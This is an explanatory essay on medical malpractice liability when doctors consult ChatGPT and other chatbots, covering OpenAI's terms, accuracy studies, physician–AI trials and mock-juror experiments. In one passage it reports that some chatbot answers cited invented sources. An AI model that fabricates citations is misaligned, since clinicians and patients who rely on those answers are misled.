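A doctor who uses the public version of ChatGPT has almost no power to bargain over its standard terms. Millions of other users accept the same terms, and OpenAI has little to gain from rewriting them for one customer. The doctor can stop using the product, but can't threaten to take a large contract elsewhere as a hospital can. The doctor can still ask their malpractice insurer what it covers. Jared Kaplan, who runs the malpractice insurer Indigo, told Healthcare Brew that the company might one day offer discounts to practices that use AI proven to reduce errors.

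In 2024 Mello told Scope that, under ChatGPT's terms of use, people should not use the model for decisions that could affect someone's safety, including medical ones, and that OpenAI refused liability for any injuries. She took this as a sign that developers were worried about liability and trying to shift it to others. She added that courts have historically not enforced such disclaimers when a product's maker claims immunity for personal injuries. That applies only if software counts as a product. The legal term has traditionally covered only physical things, though Mello noted that a court had already applied it to self-driving software.

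OpenAI's more recent terms leave more room for doctors. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reports that they prohibit tailored medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", which a doctor is. When reports in November 2025 described a new restriction on medical advice, OpenAI's head of health AI, Karan Singhal, denied that the terms had just changed, according to *No change in our terms* (Kanchwala, 2025). The company still leaves much of the risk with users. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, quotes a version for users outside the United States in which they agree to use the output at their "sole risk".

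OpenAI now also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, which partly addresses Chun's privacy concern with an addendum covering patients' protected health information. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, users of the product must always verify the information and exercise independent judgment "without relying primarily or solely on the output". They may not use it to analyze medical images or heart tracings. These terms are close to what Mello and Guha advised in 2023, but they also protect OpenAI. If a doctor skips the check and a patient is hurt, the company can point out that the doctor broke the terms.

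### Where the positions part

These positions differ on three points, one of which is whether a chatbot's advice is reliable enough for doctors to use. Duffourc and Gerke, Chun, and Mello and Guha all wrote in 2023, when they had good reason to think it wasn't. But an August 2026 essay in JAMA raises the possibility that a doctor's supervision sometimes makes AI less accurate. According to a summary by epocrates, *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), clinicians are sometimes poor judges of when to trust a model. If that is right, the independent judgment that protects a doctor in court could occasionally harm the patient.

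Researchers have begun to test, with mock jurors, how juries judge a doctor who follows or rejects AI advice. Mello expects a doctor who weighs a chatbot's answer against other information to have a fairly strong defense. Patil and her co-authors fear that people will blame the doctor anyway. The AMA would rather have legislatures keep many of these cases away from malpractice juries.

The last question is when a failure to use AI becomes negligent. In 2024, Mello and Guha considered how widespread use of AI might make it riskier for doctors not to use it. Duffourc and Gerke did not address this risk, though they considered how widespread use might make relying on AI safer for doctors. The AMA's proposed shield, as Bettelheim describes it, covers physicians who use an AI product as intended, so it would not obviously help a doctor whose patient was harmed because the doctor never consulted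 one.

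## What the evidence says on the points in dispute

### How good the answers are

Seven weeks before Mello and Guha's essay appeared, another Stanford group released early results from a test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. Stanford HAI's *How Well Do Large Language Models Support Clinician Information Needs?* (2023) describes how the researchers tested the models on 64 questions from real care. Clinicians had sent these questions to an expert consultation service, which answered them by analyzing patient records. One question was whether peak blood sugar differs between patients who take ibuprofen and those who take acetaminophen. Twelve clinicians then compared the models' answers with the service's.

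The researchers judged 91 percent of GPT-3.5's answers and 93 percent of GPT-4's to be safe. Most of the unsafe answers were judged unsafe because they cited invented sources. But only 21 percent of GPT-3.5's answers and 41 percent of GPT-4's agreed with the service, and the wording varied widely when the researchers asked the same question on another day. In the final count of 66 questions, most raters thought GPT-4 matched the service on 13 and contradicted it on 15. The raters reached no majority on 35 questions, which suggests that expert witnesses could have trouble telling a jury whether a chatbot's answer was sound.

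Those models are now outdated. By 2026 researchers were debating whether general chatbots had overtaken AI products built for doctors. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a study that Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone published in Nature Medicine in June. They compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two specialized products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models did better on 500 questions from two standard tests and on 100 questions based on doctors' real queries, for which physicians ranked the answers without knowing which system had written them.

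Both companies criticized the study. The standard tests are a weak point because general models may have been trained on the questions and answers. The journal's peer reviewers had raised this problem, so Oermann's team added the 100 new questions. OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competitor. Oermann replied that the researchers had disclosed their relevant interests. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, found the 100 questions the more convincing evidence but thought ranking whole answers would favor the more fluent general models. OpenEvidence came out ahead in a later study, but the company had helped collect the data and paid the physicians who judged the answers.

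Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, also ranked the specialized tools first, and have since extended the work with tests from spring 2026. They built 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to Stanford specialists, and had 29 physicians rate thousands of possible actions by how much each would help or harm the patient. Depending on the system, the AI's advice contained a potentially severe error in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, while doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37 percent.

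In one of their cases, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy infusion and wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised giving the drug again, more slowly and with medicines to reduce the reaction. Both plans are orderly and detailed, and a busy doctor could easily accept either.

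The rankings conflict, so a patient's expert witness would struggle to argue that choosing a general chatbot over a medical one was careless in itself. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released stronger models since these tests, so the error rates are probably lower now.

The kind of error may matter more than the rate. More than four-fifths of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a crucial test. A doctor who looks up everything a chatbot recommends will catch a wrong dose but may not notice a missing test. Mello and Guha's advice to use chatbots only as a supplement addresses this problem only if the doctor reads the guideline for the whole condition, rather than just checking the chatbot's list. Wu and colleagues warn, however, that their strict automated grader often counted a step as missing when the model had only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counseling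 or follow-up.

### Whether doctors do better with a chatbot

An accurate chatbot doesn't necessarily make its user more accurate. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to use conventional references, either alone or with GPT-4. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. Graders gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92 percent.

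According to Stanford HAI's *Can AI Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy?*, many of the doctors apparently disagreed with the chatbot or disregarded it. Jonathan Chen, the trial's senior author, suggested another reason for the gap. Once doctors think they have the diagnosis, they may not bother to write out the reasoning that earns points. If so, the scores exaggerate how much better GPT-4 was at diagnosis.

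A newer trial is more encouraging. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues gave 101 generalist physicians six consultation cases each. The physicians wrote plans for two cases with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked, including AI. They scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. Better models may not fully explain the different result, because this trial tested treatment plans and the earlier one mostly tested diagnosis.

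The gain was modest, and doctors with AI still scored below many AI systems working alone. Those who used the chatbot sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If their plans had also included everything GPT-5.4 suggested to them, those plans would have outscored both the originals and the chatbot's advice, because the doctors and the chatbot tended to miss different things. This finding is awkward for doctors worried about lawsuits, because a saved conversation would show which good suggestions they passed over.

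Doctors can also trust AI too much, especially when it shows its sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each. The physicians could then revise their answers after seeing an answer, with cited sources, from an AI system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Some of that rise may have come from reconsidering the question, since the study had no group that did so without AI.

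The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing the AI's answers, but also abandoned 23 right ones. When the AI was wrong and none of its citations seemed to support it, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases. When a citation did seem to support the wrong answer, they kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, but the large difference suggests that reading the passage a chatbot has picked out is a poor substitute for looking up the question independently.

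Training may not protect physicians from wrong AI advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed a trial in which such advice misled even physicians who had been taught about AI's limits. He also describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors' rate of detecting precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after AI had become routine. That study compared the same service before and after, so something else may have caused the drop, and Sánchez treats both findings as preliminary. If the effect is real and extends to chatbots, doctors could gradually lose the independent judgment that the law expects them to apply.

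None of these chatbot studies followed real patients. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) cautions that many claims of "superhuman" performance come from narrow tests that don't reproduce the missing information and interruptions of everyday care. Ghassemi told Spichak that there is too little evidence to say that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes. Doctors can now cite a randomized trial in which AI improved physicians' written plans, which they could not do in 2023, but the trial does not support a doctor who used the chatbot in place of their own judgment.

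### How mock jurors judge the doctor

Bettelheim reports that experts see few established precedents on how AI might change malpractice liability, even in radiology, where AI is used extensively. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public how they would decide invented cases.

The best-known experiment, published in NEJM AI in May 2025, comes from a Brown University team that includes Grayson Baird and Michael Bernstein. Participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions of the case, but 72.9 percent of participants sided with the patient when AI had flagged the bleed, compared with half when AI had missed it too, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In a second case, about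 a fatal lung cancer, 78.7 percent took the patient's side when AI had caught what the radiologist missed, again more than when AI had agreed with the radiologist.

Telling participants how often the AI makes mistakes helped the radiologist. In the version where AI also missed the bleed, the researchers told some participants its false omission rate, the share of its all-clear results that are wrong. The share of participants who sided with the patient fell from half to one-third. Participants who were told error rates also judged radiologists who had disagreed with the AI less harshly, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. A defense lawyer would therefore want the jury to hear how many false alarms a tool raises.

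The team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects whether people blame the radiologist for a missed diagnosis. The study had 282 participants, according to the abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. In every version of the case they read, AI flagged the scan as abnormal and the radiologist missed the bleed. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75 percent blamed the radiologist when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had looked twice. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that a second reading takes longer but should reduce liability when the radiologist misses something.

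This is the most direct experimental support for Mello's advice to record why a clinician rejected a recommendation. Jurors can give credit for a second look only if they learn about it. Careful checking is still far from complete protection, since more than half of the participants blamed a radiologist who had looked twice.

Experiments on treatment advice come closer to what a doctor asks a chatbot. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) showed each of 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios in which a patient was harmed after an AI recommended standard or unusual treatment and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) write that the American experiments suggest lay jurors are more likely to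 hold physicians liable for rejecting AI's recommendations. Legal scholars had predicted instead that following unusual advice from AI would increase a doctor's liability.

Lay people's reactions to a short written case count against the view of the stricter lawyers of 2023, who saw reliance on ChatGPT as the main danger. But real jurors must take the standard of care from expert witnesses, and these reactions can't show how that testimony would affect a verdict. Jurors also deliberate, and other jurors may change the mind of one who blames the doctor at first.

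The radiology results are harder still to apply to ChatGPT. Unlike a scan-reading program, a chatbot has no single error rate, and its error rate on a general test would be a poor guide to its accuracy on a particular doctor's question. The doctor's lawyer might therefore have no equivalent of the error rate that led mock jurors to be lenient. On the other hand, ignoring a chatbot's vague suggestion of five possible diagnoses is easier to excuse than ignoring an alert that marks a bleed on a scan.

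Fear of such verdicts could change how doctors practice. Bernstein warned that radiologists might order unnecessary follow-up scans because disagreeing with AI feels risky. Others might not use AI at all. In *It's still 100% on me* (2026), Mansi, Kim and colleagues interviewed 19 American physicians about an imaginary AI tool that recommends drugs and doses. The physicians said uncertainty about their legal liability would lead them to avoid its recommendations. Nineteen interviews can't show how common this reaction is, but it is the overcaution Mello feared.

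### What doctors now expect of one another

Surveys show that AI has become part of ordinary medical practice since May 2023. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* cites a March 2026 report from Doximity, an online network for doctors, in which 74 percent of physicians said they used AI daily, up ten percentage points in a year. OpenEvidence told Spichak that it reaches an estimated 40 percent of physicians.

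The Doximity figure, like the American Medical Association's survey, covers AI in general, so it presumably includes doctors who use AI only to draft visit notes. A lawyer trying to establish what is customary would need to know how many doctors in the specialty consult a chatbot about the kind of decision in dispute, and what they do with the answer.

Suppose a man tells his family doctor that he has been tired for months, he is losing weight and his skin is getting darker. The doctor blames stress and never asks a chatbot. The man has Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands make too little of certain hormones, and he later collapses. His lawyer argues that a chatbot would have named the disease.

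Under a strict custom standard, the patient's expert would have to say that family doctors usually take a puzzling case to a chatbot. Although 74 percent of physicians use AI daily, that doesn't prove such a custom. Under section 5 of the new Restatement, the expert could instead say that family doctors would regard it as incompetent to settle on "stress" without some second opinion, and that a chatbot was the quickest available. The expert could cite the trial by Wu and colleagues, in which generalists wrote better plans when they had access to AI. The doctor's expert would answer that the trial measured written plans, not patients' health, and that a textbook or a call to a colleague would have worked just as well.

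Causation would be difficult to prove under either standard. The patient would have to show that the chatbot would probably have suggested Addison's disease and that the doctor would then have tested for it. The doctors in the trial often passed over good suggestions. A sensible lawyer would probably leave AI out of the case and argue that any competent family doctor should have recognized the symptoms.

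Suppose the doctor did ask the chatbot and accepted its answer that stress was the cause. Under the custom standard, the spread of AI helps the doctor because consulting a chatbot no longer looks unusual. But the surveys count doctors who consult AI, not those who accept its answers unchecked, and the patient's expert would emphasize that difference.

Under section 5, the expert would ask what other family doctors think of accepting such an answer. Comments from two physicians who spoke to Spichak suggest what the testimony might be. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at a medical education center, looks up simple facts such as drug doses in OpenEvidence and asks a general model for a second opinion on tricky cases. Joel Selanikio, a pediatrician at Georgetown, prefers OpenEvidence's answers but said it would be "crazy" to follow every recommendation for every patient. If most doctors share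 Selanikio's view, a doctor who let the chatbot decide could be found negligent even though nearly everyone in the specialty uses one.
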